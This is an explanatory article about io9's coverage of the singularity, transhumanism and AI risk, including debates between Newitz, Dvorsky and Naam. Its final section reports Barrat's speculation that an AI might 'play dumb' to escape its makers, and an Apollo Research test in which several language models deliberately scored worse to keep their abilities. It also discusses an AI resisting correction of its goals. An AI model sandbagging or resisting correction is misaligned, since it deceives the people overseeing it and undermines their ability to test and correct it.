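# io9 and its coverage of the singularity, AGI and AI risk

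## What was io9, and why did a science fiction site cover the singularity?

io9 is a website about science fiction which, for its first eight years, also covered science and the future. Gawker Media, the New York blog company behind Gawker and Gizmodo, launched it on January 2, 2008, with the journalist Annalee Newitz as editor. In 2015 the company folded it into Gizmodo, its technology site, and it survives there as a section.

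In the years between, io9's writers explained the technological singularity to a general audience, in the same feed as movie trailers. The term means a predicted point after which technology, usually smarter-than-human AI, changes life in ways that people before it could not foresee. Newitz argued against the idea, while George Dvorsky, a later hire with a transhumanist background, warned readers to take it seriously.

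### How the site began

In 2007 Newitz was a contributing editor at Wired when Lockhart Steele, Gawker Media's managing editor, emailed to suggest coffee. Steele wanted a smart blog about science fiction and the future. Newitz told the story in a fifth-anniversary post on io9 (2013). Newitz wrote a detailed plan and within a few weeks was discussing *Battlestar Galactica* over instant messages with Nick Denton, the company's founder. Gawker hired Newitz that May.

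Denton had a reputation for snark, but he wanted io9 to be optimistic. In a farewell post on Gizmodo in November 2015, Newitz recalled eight years later that Denton wanted more than pop culture, and paraphrased his aim as "a beacon of optimistic futurism, full of beautiful art and ideas". Newitz insisted on science stories from the start, though Denton had doubts before he agreed. In an interview for Locus' *Spotlight on* series, Newitz described pushing hard for a site that was half science and half science fiction. The science half allowed io9 to cover the singularity as a scientific subject as well as a theme in novels.

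io9 was modeled on *Omni*, the magazine that Kathy Keeton and Bob Guccione started in 1978, which ran science journalism next to science fiction. Newitz remembers, in *We came from the future* on their site Techsploitation, proposing a new *Omni* to Denton and being surprised that he liked it.

Newitz hired Charlie Jane Anders, who became the site's second editor and whom Newitz later called its co-founder. Beale's *Gawker Launches io9, A New Science Fiction Blog* lists her title at the launch as senior associate editor. Kevin Kelly, an entertainment writer (not the Kevin Kelly of Wired), and Graeme McMillan, a freelancer, joined them. For three months the group wrote full time on a test blog that almost nobody could see.

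They also had no name for the site. Denton wanted Futurista, but a domain squatter had it, and they considered names as bad as Futuretron. Then a friend of Newitz's, the programmer who wrote the network scanner Nmap, mentioned that he owned io9.com. It was short and sounded odd, so Gawker bought it.

The name meant nothing, and Newitz made up a meaning afterwards. In the site's launch post, an io9 is a low-grade brain implant from the 2070s that companies sold as a cheap time machine. It tunes in to "tachyon waves" (tachyons are hypothetical faster-than-light particles) and gives its user vivid images of possible futures. The implants are so addictive, and drive so many people mad, that governments outlaw them. "io9ers" are the early users who keep upgrading themselves with untested technology.

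The post ends by crediting the novelist Ken MacLeod with a ruder term for these people, "rapture fuckers". MacLeod's *Newton's Wake* (2004) takes place after a "Hard Rapture", in which Earth's AIs evolve explosively into godlike beings. So the joke behind the site's name was already partly at the expense of singularity fans. For the tenth anniversary, Newitz and Anders wrote a longer version of the joke on io9. In it, nobody can tell whether the visions are accurate, because no user actually travels to the future, and sceptical scientists cite computer models in which a dystopia is the likelier outcome.

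Newitz's launch manifesto for io9, *Addicted to the Future*, opens by attacking people who sell shoddy ways of seeing the future. Some of them promise more of the same with shinier toys, Newitz wrote, and others announce that work as we know it is about to end. io9 would be the "visionary watchdog" that exposed them. Newitz also wrote that "the future isn't always fictional" and pointed readers to laboratories where people were already making new species. Newitz wanted io9 both to mock bad predictions and to offer better ones, and it was never obvious whether the singularity called for mockery or for better predictions.

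### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. In a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam used the word without reference to thinking machines, recalling a conversation about how technological progress kept accelerating and seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

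In 1965, I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He argued that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and this process would leave human ability far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

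Whether the explosion happens depends on how fast the problem gets harder. Suppose the first machine needs a year to design a successor twice as able, and a machine twice as able does the same job in half the time. If the difficulty stays the same, the redesigns take a year, six months, three months and so on, and however many there are, they all fit inside two years. If the difficulty doubles each time, it cancels the gain in ability, and every redesign takes a year. If it more than doubles, each redesign takes longer than the last. Good's argument doesn't establish which of these is true of real machines, and much of the later dispute is about that.

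Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science in San Diego, gave the idea its modern name. He first set out his version in print in *Omni* in January 1983. He wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, he predicted that within thirty years humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. He wrote that it could come from a single computer, a large network, a close link between computers and their users, or biological improvement of the human brain.

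He also described the singularity as a problem for his fellow novelists. Writers who tried to extrapolate technology honestly kept running into "an opaque wall across the future", because they could not say what minds greater than theirs would do. I think the best short answer to why a science fiction site would care is that one of the idea's main authors was a science fiction writer who published it in the magazine io9 copied and thought it threatened the genre.

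Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the idea to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), less than three years before io9 launched. He projected that the price of computing would keep falling exponentially for decades, and he predicted the singularity for 2045. He expected people to merge with their machines rather than be left behind by them.

Several related terms recur in io9's coverage. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a human can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds human ability across most domains, and Good's intelligence explosion is one proposed route from AGI to ASI. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. Many transhumanists, including Kurzweil, look forward to a singularity, but a person can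 want a longer life without expecting an intelligence explosion, or fear an explosion without wanting any implants.

### Plot device and forecast

When Anders left io9 in April 2016, she explained the thinking behind the site in a farewell post. She and Newitz had started from the claim that science fiction had in some sense "come true", because astronomers were finding planets around other stars and laboratories were sequencing individual people's DNA. So they thought science fiction was the pop culture best able to comment on the present. It had also gone mainstream, so they thought a site about it should be written for everybody and waste no time on nostalgia.

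This thesis is only a limited reason to take the singularity seriously, since the discovery that exoplanets are real is no evidence about superintelligence. But io9's writers could use it to justify taking an idea from a novel and asking whether it might happen. Newitz made this explicit in a second manifesto on io9 (2014), writing that "no one strand of thought would be dominant" and that even wild forecasts deserved consideration. Newitz added, with some exaggeration, that "often, the weirdest notions about the future turn out to be right."

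The blog Amor Mundi replied to the new manifesto within days. *The Future Is A Hell Of A Drug* (2014), which takes its title from the older manifesto's talk of addiction, argues that "The Future" is not a place anyone could reach. People only ever arrive at another present, which remains open because so many different people help shape it. On this view, the premise of sending dispatches from the future is mistaken, regardless of any particular prediction.

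The blog format made it easy to mix the two kinds of writing. io9 published a running stream of posts with reader comments underneath, and many posts were a single paragraph passing on somebody else's news. *We're closer to becoming real cyborgs than most people realize*, for instance, summarises a New York Times story about brain-computer interfaces, in which the reporter picked out a picture on her phone using only her brainwaves. The writer then asks whether we are closer than we think to becoming true cyborgs, though the headline presents this as fact.

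Longer pieces included lists, interviews, book excerpts, essays and "backgrounders", which explained a concept from scratch. A superintelligent computer could appear as a plot device in a film review, as a forecast with a date in a backgrounder, and easily as both in an interview with a novelist. This mix was a large part of what made io9 a good place to meet the idea, since someone who came for the film might stay for the forecast. The drawback was that the tone hardly changed between the two. On an early "about" page, the staff described their job as getting readers ready for the day "when humans evolve into hyperintelligent squid creatures". Nobody would mistake that for a prediction, but it was harder to tell whether many of the site's other claims were meant as predictions.

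Readers could push back in the comments. Anders wrote that the staff worked to keep the comments friendly and limit abuse, and she called the commenters the smartest community she had ever dealt with. The editors also sometimes asked readers what to cover. One post invites them to name areas of science or science fiction that the site should explore more.

### From site to section

The staff grew from three at the launch to 14 by April 2014. In January 2015, Gawker Media made Newitz editor-in-chief of Gizmodo and gave io9 to Anders, under a plan to bring the two sites together as a "Future Initiative". *Annalee Newitz to Institute Future Initiative at Gizmodo* (Stubby the Rocket, 2015) quoted Newitz's hope for journalism that joined "speculative wonder with skepticism and hard truths". io9 had been trying to do something close to that all along, and the plan added a technology desk.

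It lasted less than a year in that form. On November 17, 2015, Denton committed the company to seven core brands in a staff memo published by Poynter (2015). io9 was not one of them and appeared only as "cultural coverage" inside Gizmodo, which was getting a new editor, Katie Drummond. CBR's *io9 to become part of Gizmodo* reported that Anders told readers on Twitter io9 would continue as a section under her and the old articles would stay online.

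Newitz left on November 30 to become tech culture editor at Ars Technica, saying that a year of running both sites had taught them that they wanted to write, not manage. The merger took effect on December 15, although Newitz's website dates it to 2016. In Gizmodo's *Brace Yourselves*, the site's editor put the combined staff at 30 and adopted io9's tagline, "We come from the future", for the whole publication. Anders left the following April to work on a novel. Rob Bricken, Jill Pantozzi and James Whitbrook ran the section after her, with Whitbrook in charge until 2026.

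io9 also changed owners. Gawker Media filed for bankruptcy after losing a court case to the former wrestler Hulk Hogan, and Univision Communications bought it in 2016 for $135 million. In 2019 Univision sold Gizmodo, including io9, to the investment firm Great Hill Partners, which formed G/O Media to run Gizmodo and its sister sites. The Swiss publisher Keleops bought Gizmodo in June 2024 for an undisclosed sum, a sale covered in Fortune's *Gizmodo has been sold for the third time in 8 years* (2024). Keleops still owned Gizmodo in August 2026, according to the site's *Jobs* (2026) page, and io9 was still in the site's menu.

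The section now publishes mostly entertainment news. In June 2026, *Bungie's Last 'Destiny 2' Update Is a Bittersweet Blast* (Carter, 2026) covered the end of an online shooter. In July, *Marvel Comics Finally Has a New Editor-in-Chief* (Eddy, 2026) covered a change of management at a comics publisher. In August, *The 'Dungeon Crawler Carl' TV Show Just Got a New Overlord* (Lussier, 2026) reported on a new showrunner for a television adaptation. In November, *James Gunn and Peter Safran Are Exiting DC Studios* (Lussier, 2026) reported that the two heads of the studio behind the Superman films were leaving.

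Newitz's first manifesto cited Superman as a franchise stuck in the era that produced it, and Anders recalled that the original staff tried to keep industry news off the site altogether. Gizmodo still covers AI. In October 2026 it announced a daily newsletter on the subject, in a post filed under Tech News (Gizmodo, 2026).

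## Did io9 believe in the singularity and in transhumanism?

io9 never took an official position on the singularity. Newitz, who ran the site, wrote an essay against the idea. Dvorsky, who joined in 2012, compared people who dismiss it to people who deny climate change. But the two of them meant different things by the word, and they disagreed less than their headlines suggest.

### A very broad definition

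In 2010 Newitz's io9 backgrounder *What Is The Singularity And Will You Live To See It?* defined a singularity as the moment when a civilization changes so much that earlier generations could not understand its rules and technologies. Newitz gave the example of explaining the internet to somebody in the year 1200, who could hardly grasp how it works, let alone what it means to the people who use it. To that person, we live after something like a singularity, and we will seem just as medieval to people who live after the next one.

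This is much broader than Vinge's version, which depends on minds greater than ours. Newitz reported that most people expect AI to set off the next singularity, but also listed two other candidates. One was the self-replicating molecular machine, or nanobot, which could rearrange matter atom by atom. The other was biotechnology, which might let people design new forms of life and live for hundreds of years. The definition also allows for past singularities, and Newitz suggested the industrial revolution and the information age. Even one person can have a singularity, since the novelist Catherynne Valente had proposed "personal singularities", in which somebody changes so much that their former self would not recognise them.

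Newitz wrote that AI might bring a singularity because a new kind of intelligent life would change how humans understand themselves, and because AI would help us invent other technologies much faster. The backgrounder left out Good's argument, in which the machine's most important invention is a better machine. A reader could therefore finish it knowing what people hoped for and feared, but not the main reason for thinking that AI might advance beyond our control.

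The last part collects predictions. Newitz wrote that in 1992 Vinge had given artificial intelligence thirty years, which left 12 to go. (Vinge's paper is from 1993, and he was predicting superhuman intelligence, which is much harder.) The longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey thought a child born in 2010 might live to 150, or 500. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, doubted that anyone would download a brain soon. Newitz finished with a joke that the singularity always seems to be a few decades off. The joke is fair, because the slipping date shows that forecasters were overconfident, but the singularity could still happen.

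### Potato chips and penicillin

Newitz argued against the singularity in a follow-up the same year, io9's *Why the Singularity isn't going to happen*. They began by saying that they disbelieved in it for the same reason they disbelieved in Heaven. A believer had once told Newitz that eating potato chips after the singularity would be ecstasy, because our heightened senses would take in the full "chippiness of the chip". Newitz thought he was just imagining a more intense version of something he already liked, as Sunday schools do when they describe Heaven, and called this a failure of imagination. They argued that technologies that change society also change what people want, so the future is not "the present on steroids".

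Newitz argued from history that big inventions solve some problems and create others that nobody planned for, and that people who expect paradise plan especially badly. Penicillin cured diseases that had killed people for centuries, and then bacteria evolved resistance to it. Pamphleteers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries promised that industrial machines would bring an age of leisure, but when Friedrich Engels walked through Manchester in the mid-nineteenth century, he found that pollution and factory life had wrecked people's lives. Newitz advised distrusting any story of the future in which today's problems disappear and no new ones take their place.

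This is good advice, though Newitz overstated the penicillin example. They wrote that penicillin left us "just as vulnerable to disease" in the long term, but it didn't, since people used to die of infected cuts that a course of antibiotics now clears up. Resistance wasn't a complete surprise either, because Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about it in his 1945 Nobel lecture. Newitz partly acknowledged this, writing that people could anticipate such problems if they weren't busy looking at Heaven.

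The headline is a bigger problem, because Newitz's examples support the claim that a singularity wouldn't be paradise, but none of them shows that it won't happen. Newitz even wrote that industry has changed the Earth so much that we hardly live on the same planet as people did in 1750, which is a singularity by the definition in Newitz's own backgrounder. The blog post *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) concludes that the singularity has already happened, that we call it the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. Another blogger, who thought Newitz's essay was brilliant, wrote about it under the title *The Singularity won't be Heaven*, which describes the argument better than io9's headline does.

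Newitz's essay doesn't answer Good's argument. Penicillin can't invent a better antibiotic and a dynamo can't design a better dynamo, so we can learn little from their histories about a machine that can improve itself. The philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen, describes the hypothesis in steps, with self-improvement leading to accelerating growth and then to machines far beyond their makers. A sceptic has to dispute at least one of these steps, but Newitz disputes none of them.

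Newitz was arguing only with the optimists, so the essay is also compatible with being afraid of AI. Newitz compared the future to a mutated bacterium "that you never saw coming", and a superintelligence with the wrong goals would fit that description. Some later critics did attack the fear of AI. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020), for example, complains that people who worry about machine learning suddenly exploding overlook corporate surveillance and search engines that demean Black women.

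### Dvorsky's seven myths

Dvorsky argued with the optimists too. His article *The Worst Lies You've Been Told About the Singularity*, which Gizmodo Australia also ran, lists seven myths. The first is that the singularity is not going to happen, which is nearly Newitz's headline, though Dvorsky didn't name Newitz. He labelled this myth "Singularity denialism" and called it probably the worst of the seven. He considered artificial superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity, except perhaps for weapons built with nanotechnology.

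Most of the other myths come from enthusiasts. Dvorsky thought a superintelligence probably wouldn't be conscious. He pictured vastly more powerful versions of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, or Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show Jeopardy, with "nobody home". So the sceptics' claim that machines can never reproduce human consciousness was irrelevant. He denied that greater intelligence must bring kindness. He accused Kurzweil's followers of confusing the singularity with the steady acceleration of all technology, which leaves out the intelligence explosion. He also rejected the idea that little would change after the singularity, because a machine out of control could do anything the laws of physics allow.

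Dvorsky was just as critical of two popular transhumanist hopes. He rejected the common expectation that humans would keep up with AI by merging with their machines. He thought implants and uploading would develop more slowly than AI, mostly for ethical reasons, and that the intelligence explosion would start in one system, or a small group of systems, that suddenly began improving itself while everybody else looked on. The second hope was that humans would become gods. He allowed that survivors might share great powers as a hive mind, but he doubted that an individual brain could take much enhancement. He quoted the futurist Michael Anissimov, who thought insanity would be one of the most prominent side effects, because most changes to something as finely tuned as a brain would look like madness.

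Neither Dvorsky nor Newitz believed the singularity would bring abundance for everyone. Newitz thought new technology always brings new trouble, and Dvorsky thought the machine would have no reason to share.

Dvorsky's grounds for expecting the singularity at all were weaker. He wrote that Moore's law was continuing unhindered, that brain mapping and AI were advancing, and that no insurmountable obstacles lay ahead. The last claim is only an assertion. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It is evidence that hardware gets cheaper, but not that anyone knows what program to run on it. Dvorsky made much the same objection when he told Kurzweil's followers that accelerating change is not an intelligence explosion. His better argument was that there are enormous commercial and military incentives to build powerful AI. He also called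 the singularity impossible to predict, yet expected it to be unconscious, sudden and local.

The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam gave a neater reply to the appeal to Moore's law in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. He wrote that Intel already uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. This makes Intel a self-improving, superhuman intelligence of a sort. It has helped to drive Moore's law, but the doublings have continued at roughly the same pace, without an intelligence explosion.

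### The debate with Naam

Dvorsky and Naam's debate grew out of Erik Sofge's Popular Science article *The End Is A.I.*, which described the singularity as science fiction's "faith-based initiative". Sofge noted that novelists and screenwriters tend not to explain how a machine becomes self-aware. In *The Terminator*, the military computer Skynet simply "got smart". Real researchers had been almost as vague and much too optimistic. Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted human-level AI in three to eight years. Sofge also argued that reaching superintelligence requires understanding the human brain, which nobody does. He quoted Naam in support, and the article annoyed Dvorsky so much that he contacted Naam.

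In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* (2014), Dvorsky and Naam agreed on a good deal. Naam was certain that smarter-than-human machines are possible in principle. He objected first to the word "singularity", since its mathematical sense implies a leap to infinity, and a machine twice as smart as a human can't make itself infinitely smart. It was also so vague and grand that people offered it as the answer to illness, poverty and climate change. Dvorsky replied that nobody was claiming infinity, only a rise to something "pretty damned high in fairly short order". But he accepted that the term had lost all meaning and said it was time to retire it. He preferred "intelligence explosion".

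Naam's second objection was to a fast take-off, in which an AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in a very short time. He argued that many interesting problems get harder much faster than computers get better. He mentioned NP-hard problems, for which no known method avoids an explosion of work as the problem grows, and said that exponentially more computing power yields only roughly linear progress on them. He also pointed to drug research, where progress has been slowing exponentially, a trend called Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards).

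Naam had put numbers on the idea in his own essay. Suppose that difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, so that a mind twice as intelligent takes four times the work to design, and that a team has built an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. The AI can do twice the team's work in the same time, so it can build a successor that is more intelligent than itself by a factor of the square root of two, or about 40%. That successor can manage an improvement of only 19%. Each factor is the square root of the one before, and together they multiply to 2 (1.41 × 1.19 × 1.09 and so on), so intelligence levels off at twice that of the first AI.

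The ceiling depends on Naam's unstated assumption that every generation gets the same amount of time. Without that limit, each doubling needs four times the work at twice the speed, so it takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows but never stops. That still isn't a fast take-off, so his main conclusion holds if the squared relationship is right. But Naam borrowed that relationship from the fastest approximate methods in computational chemistry, offered it only as an analogy, and gave no evidence that designing minds gets harder at the same rate. An AI that could acquire more computers along the way would also do better than he calculated. Dvorsky similarly argued in the debate that running many processors in parallel could make up for a lack of power.

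On take-off in general, Dvorsky said he was "still on the fence". This is a significant concession, because in his list of myths a sudden and local explosion was one of his two reasons for thinking that humans would be left behind. If the explosion is slow, people have more time to merge with their machines, or at least to react.

Naam and Dvorsky never settled what kind of AI to worry about. Naam had told Popular Science that the field was building better specialised systems and wasn't heading towards general AI. Dvorsky answered that specialised systems were dangerous enough. He imagined a growing population of them competing for resources and outperforming humans "over a broad range of domains", but a population that could do that would hardly be narrow. Naam's description was fair in 2014 but no longer is, because a single language model can now write software, translate and answer questions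 about law. In his essay, Naam had also argued that companies have no incentive to build strong AI. His example was a self-driving car that might refuse to take you where you want to go, which is only a reason not to build a machine with a will of its own. He agreed that there would be lots of demand for an AI secretary that could carry out complex instructions, and Dvorsky's worry would apply to such a secretary even if it had no feelings.

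They also disagreed about defences. Naam said that corporations and high-frequency trading programs already act in ways that nobody fully controls, and that people cope. He added that he got less spam than he had ten years earlier. Dvorsky thought that a superintelligence would get past any firewall or filter, and he cited Stuxnet, a computer worm that he attributed to the United States and Israel, as an early example of what was coming. Naam favoured resilience. He argued that cheap gene sequencing might help a terrorist to design a virus, but that it also helps a doctor in the field to identify one. Both men expected an arms race in military AI, but Naam still finished by calling himself "wildly optimistic".

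### Transhumanism, with jokes

io9 was fond of transhumanism and made fun of it constantly. When the transhumanist magazine H+ launched with a computer-generated woman on its cover, wearing a lip stud that doubled as her digital organiser, io9's *Can Futurism Escape the 1990s?* observed that this was almost exactly the future people had predicted in 1992. The writer thought the singularity was getting further away. We might cure a few cancers and get most of Africa online, but we wouldn't cure death, and readers should "plan to wear jeans".

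The site then had a friendly chat with the magazine's editor, R. U. Sirius. In io9's *Transhumanist Tech Is A Boner Pill That Sets Up a Firewall Against Billy Joel*, he pointed out that many transhumanists don't believe in the singularity. He was somewhat sceptical himself, though he found Kurzweil's argument interesting.

In 2010 io9 ran a "posthumanity week" about what might come after *Homo sapiens*. The introduction, *Posthumanity*, promised to fuel readers' "posthuman fantasies" with book lists and "futurist rants", and let them decide whether a posthuman future would be good. Because the week coincided with *Iron Man 2*, io9 also estimated the cost of the hero's suit. The most sceptical contribution was *Your Posthumanism Is Boring Me*, by a guest, the futurist Jamais Cascio. He wrote that newspapers in 1978 had treated Louise Brown, the first baby born through in-vitro fertilisation,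 as the start of a race of superbabies. Within a generation the procedure was ordinary and rather troublesome, and he expected the same of every other enhancement.

### Dvorsky's other job

Dvorsky was already active in the transhumanist movement when he joined io9. He helped found the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with close ties to the movement, and chaired its board. A biography on the institute's site, IEET's *Journalism, Human Enhancement & The Singularity* (2013), calls him "Canada's leading agenda-driven futurist/activist" and says he co-founded the Toronto Transhumanist Association and sat on the board of Humanity Plus, the movement's international organisation.

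Dvorsky also wrote a blog, Sentient Developments. *The Brain Preservation Foundation* (June 2010), a post there, describes his visit to a Harvard laboratory turning mouse brains into plastic to map their connections. The foundation hoped that people could one day preserve their own brains this way and come back to life. He called the work "transhumanism under construction" and asked readers to donate, since "your life may depend on it".

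io9 was open about this. When it introduced him to readers, it named the institute and his position there, and joked that the staff had installed his brain implant. Gizmodo, where he is now a senior editor, is less open. His Gizmodo profile, *George Dvorsky*, mentions futurism and bioethics but not transhumanism or the institute, although IEET's *Board of Directors* page still lists him as chair.

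Dvorsky's advocacy seems to have affected his choice of subjects and sources more than his conclusions. Less than three years after appealing for donations to preserve brains, he wrote io9's *You Might Never Upload Your Brain Into a Computer* (the original headline said "Probably" instead of "Might"), which gave eight reasons why nobody may ever copy a mind into a machine. The first was the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis's claim, made at a scientific meeting, that the brain is not computable. Dvorsky dismissed doubts about processing power by again appealing to Moore's law, but he also argued that we could never be sure an uploaded mind was conscious, that early attempts might be horribly cruel to the animal or person involved, and that somebody could hack or delete you afterwards.

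The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a fellow of Dvorsky's own institute, answered all eight objections in order in *Countering Objections to Mind Uploading* (2013). Dvorsky had thanked the philosopher David Pearce for help with the article, and IEET's *Senior Fellows* page now lists both Pearce and Naam, though it doesn't give the dates they joined. Readers got real arguments, but often between people who already agreed that enhancing humans was a good idea.

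io9's *Is human super-intelligence a bad idea?* shows the same limit. It criticises transhumanists for their "fetishization of intelligence", but nobody in it suggests leaving people as they are. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told the site that we call people intelligent for doing things that brains are bad at, such as chess, and overlook the skill it takes to get to work on time with children to drop off and a train to catch. The philosopher Mark Walker, who now sits on the IEET's board, worried about brilliant physicists with no virtues and proposed enhancing happiness instead.

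The harshest critic of all this was Dale Carrico, who writes the blog Amor Mundi. Newitz had promised a watchdog that would expose charlatans, but Carrico complained in *The Future Is A Hell Of A Drug* that readers were more likely to find charlatans on io9 than to see anyone challenge them. He was unfair to Newitz's essay and to the advice about jeans, but he had a point about whom the site invited. He also reported that when a reader in io9's comments warned Newitz about the fine line between optimism and overstatement, Newitz replied that cuts to research and campaigns against vaccines were far more dangerous than any article promising immortality. Carrico answered, rightly, that something can be a problem without being the only one. io9 had published de Grey's remark about living to 500 without asking anyone else whether it was plausible.

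## What did io9 teach readers about the danger of AI, and has it held up?

From 2013 on, io9 ran several long articles about why advanced AI might be dangerous. Dvorsky wrote most of them and relied heavily on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies how to make superintelligence safe. He interviewed its director and deputy director and quoted its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Most of the arguments also appear in MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. They have held up fairly well, but io9 mostly expected a different kind of AI from the kind we have now, so some of them apply differently.

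### A machine that improves itself

Dvorsky explained recursive self-improvement in *How Artificial Superintelligence Will Give Birth To Itself*, which Gizmodo's Australian edition also ran. The term means an AI improving its own design, which makes it better at the next improvement. It is Good's intelligence explosion carried out by a single machine. People can learn more, but they can't redesign their own brains. Yudkowsky argued that an AI could rewrite its own code from scratch, and so might make a huge jump in ability once it passed some threshold. He also warned against judging the speed of a finished AI by the slow pace of AI research.

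Dvorsky admitted that no such machine existed, and that the nearest thing was software that writes software. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker and author of the AI-risk book *Our Final Invention*, told him about genetic programming, which evolves programs by trial and selection. One project was trying to make a program teach itself to write "Hello World!" in a language with only eight commands. Dvorsky conceded that this was brute force and that calling it AI was a bit of a stretch.

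James Miller, an economist and the author of *Singularity Rising*, gave Dvorsky four reasons why an AI might not modify itself:

1. Its code might make it not want to.
2. The first human-level AI might need so much hardware that for a while it couldn't get any more.
3. It might be a copy of a human brain, made before anyone understood brains. It would then be as hard to modify as Miller finds his son's copy of Minecraft.
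4. An AI with an ultimate goal wouldn't want to change that goal, because it would then be less likely to achieve it.

The fourth reason doesn't really limit self-improvement, because an AI can leave its goal alone and improve everything else. Miller went on to say that it could make its software more efficient or steal better hardware. But the fourth reason does matter for safety. Miller hoped that an AI that started out friendly would take care to stay friendly. By the same reasoning, an AI that started out with a bad goal would resist anyone who tried to correct it.

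### The machine we got

Dvorsky thought a superintelligence might start as a brain emulation but would more likely come from an "expert system" tasked with improving its own intelligence. Strictly, an expert system is a program built from rules that human experts supply, though io9 used the term for almost any narrow AI. Today's leading systems are large neural networks, not brain emulations or expert systems in the strict sense. They contain billions of adjustable numbers, which a training process sets using huge amounts of text and other data, and nobody writes the resulting rules.

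io9's readers did get one good tip about this, in an excerpt from the book. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, wrote that neural networks would "likely play a big role in AGI systems". He had learned that Good himself took them seriously. In 1960 IBM asked Good to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network that learned to recognise simple patterns, and Good thought such networks were as likely as ordinary programming to lead to an intelligent machine. Barrat also called them black boxes, since nobody understands what happens between input and output, and concluded that they can never be "truly and verifiably" safe. "Never" is too strong, because researchers have worked out what some parts of these networks do. But nobody can yet check a whole one.

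All this makes Miller's second and third reasons look better than they did at the time. A neural network can't improve itself much by rewriting its source code, because most of its ability is in its numerical weights, which are about as hard to edit by hand as a brain. To get a much better model, a company usually trains a new one, which takes an enormous amount of computing.

But AI can help with the training. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests pick the best ones. AlphaEvolve sped up one piece of the software used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their training time by 1%. Gemini models were proposing the changes, so this was recursive self-improvement on a very small scale. It also resembles Miller's suggestion to Dvorsky that an AI could make many slightly different copies of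 itself, test them and keep the best. AI companies now use their models for a much larger share of their programming and research.

### How fast?

Barrat told Dvorsky that he believed in a fast take-off, because a computer can work around the clock, search databases quickly and perhaps copy itself to have many copies work on one problem. But he also said it was hard to know how quickly an AI could improve itself, and he advised assuming a fast take-off to be safe. That's a reasonable way to plan, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down, but it isn't evidence that a fast take-off will happen.

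A lot depends on how long each redesign takes. In the made-up example of Good's machine, the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so they all fit inside two years. If each takes a quarter longer instead, the first ten take about 33 years. Even redesigns that keep getting quicker could still lead to a slow take-off. If each takes 1% less time than the one before, the whole series takes 100 years. You would also need to know how much each improvement adds, and Barrat and Miller didn't estimate either that or the pace.

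Naam was in effect predicting the slower cases when he objected that the problems get harder faster than the machines get better. AI has improved very quickly so far, but this has taken years, thousands of people and vast numbers of chips. That doesn't refute Barrat, who was talking about what happens once an AI can do the whole job itself.

Dvorsky himself thought the real danger was that people would be "collateral damage as advanced AGIs battle it out for supremacy", rather than the targets of a deliberate attack. Even a little self-preservation might push rival AIs into an arms race. Miller similarly thought an AI would hurry to upgrade itself in case another AI did so first and took everything.

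I think this worry fits badly with a fast take-off. If one machine went from human level to superintelligence in a few days, it would probably have no rival to fight. A contest needs several AIs of similar strength, which is more likely if the take-off is slow. Competing companies in the United States and China now have several strong models, so the rivals exist, but for now the competition is mainly between the companies and governments.

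Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. But in a 1998 biographical note that Barrat got from Good's former assistant, Good wrote, in the third person, that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

Barrat suggested that scientists could restrict an early AGI's access to networks and hardware, but he warned that an AI nearing human level might "play dumb" with its makers until it understood its surroundings well enough to escape. This was speculation at the time. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI for deception, gave several language models an arithmetic test and told them in a document that if they scored above 50%, the developers would remove their arithmetic skills. Three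 of the models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then scored worse on purpose. The test was artificial and none of the models was trying to escape, but Barrat was right that an AI could hide its abilities and that this would make it harder to test.

### The Muehlhauser interview

io9's *Can we build an artificial superintelligence that won't kill us?* is the clearest explanation of MIRI's position that the site published. Dvorsky interviewed Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute. Muehlhauser had come across Good's paper in 2010, while working as a network administrator in Los Angeles, and had assumed that such an important problem must have hundreds of millions of dollars behind it. He found that fewer than five people in the world were working on it full time.

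He thought people might learn to control a self-improving AI if they had 50 years to tinker and make mistakes. He doubted they would get the chance, partly because of self-improvement and partly because of what he and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom called a computing overhang. Suppose computers keep getting cheaper, but nobody can work out how to program general intelligence. When somebody does, a huge stock of cheap computers will be ready to run the program, and AIs could soon outnumber people.

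Muehlhauser was right to expect lots of copies, though the reason turned out to be different. Researchers got to capable AI largely by using much more computing, so there was no great stock of idle machines that lacked only the right idea. But training a model takes far more computing than running it, so once the training is over, the company can run a great many copies on the same chips.

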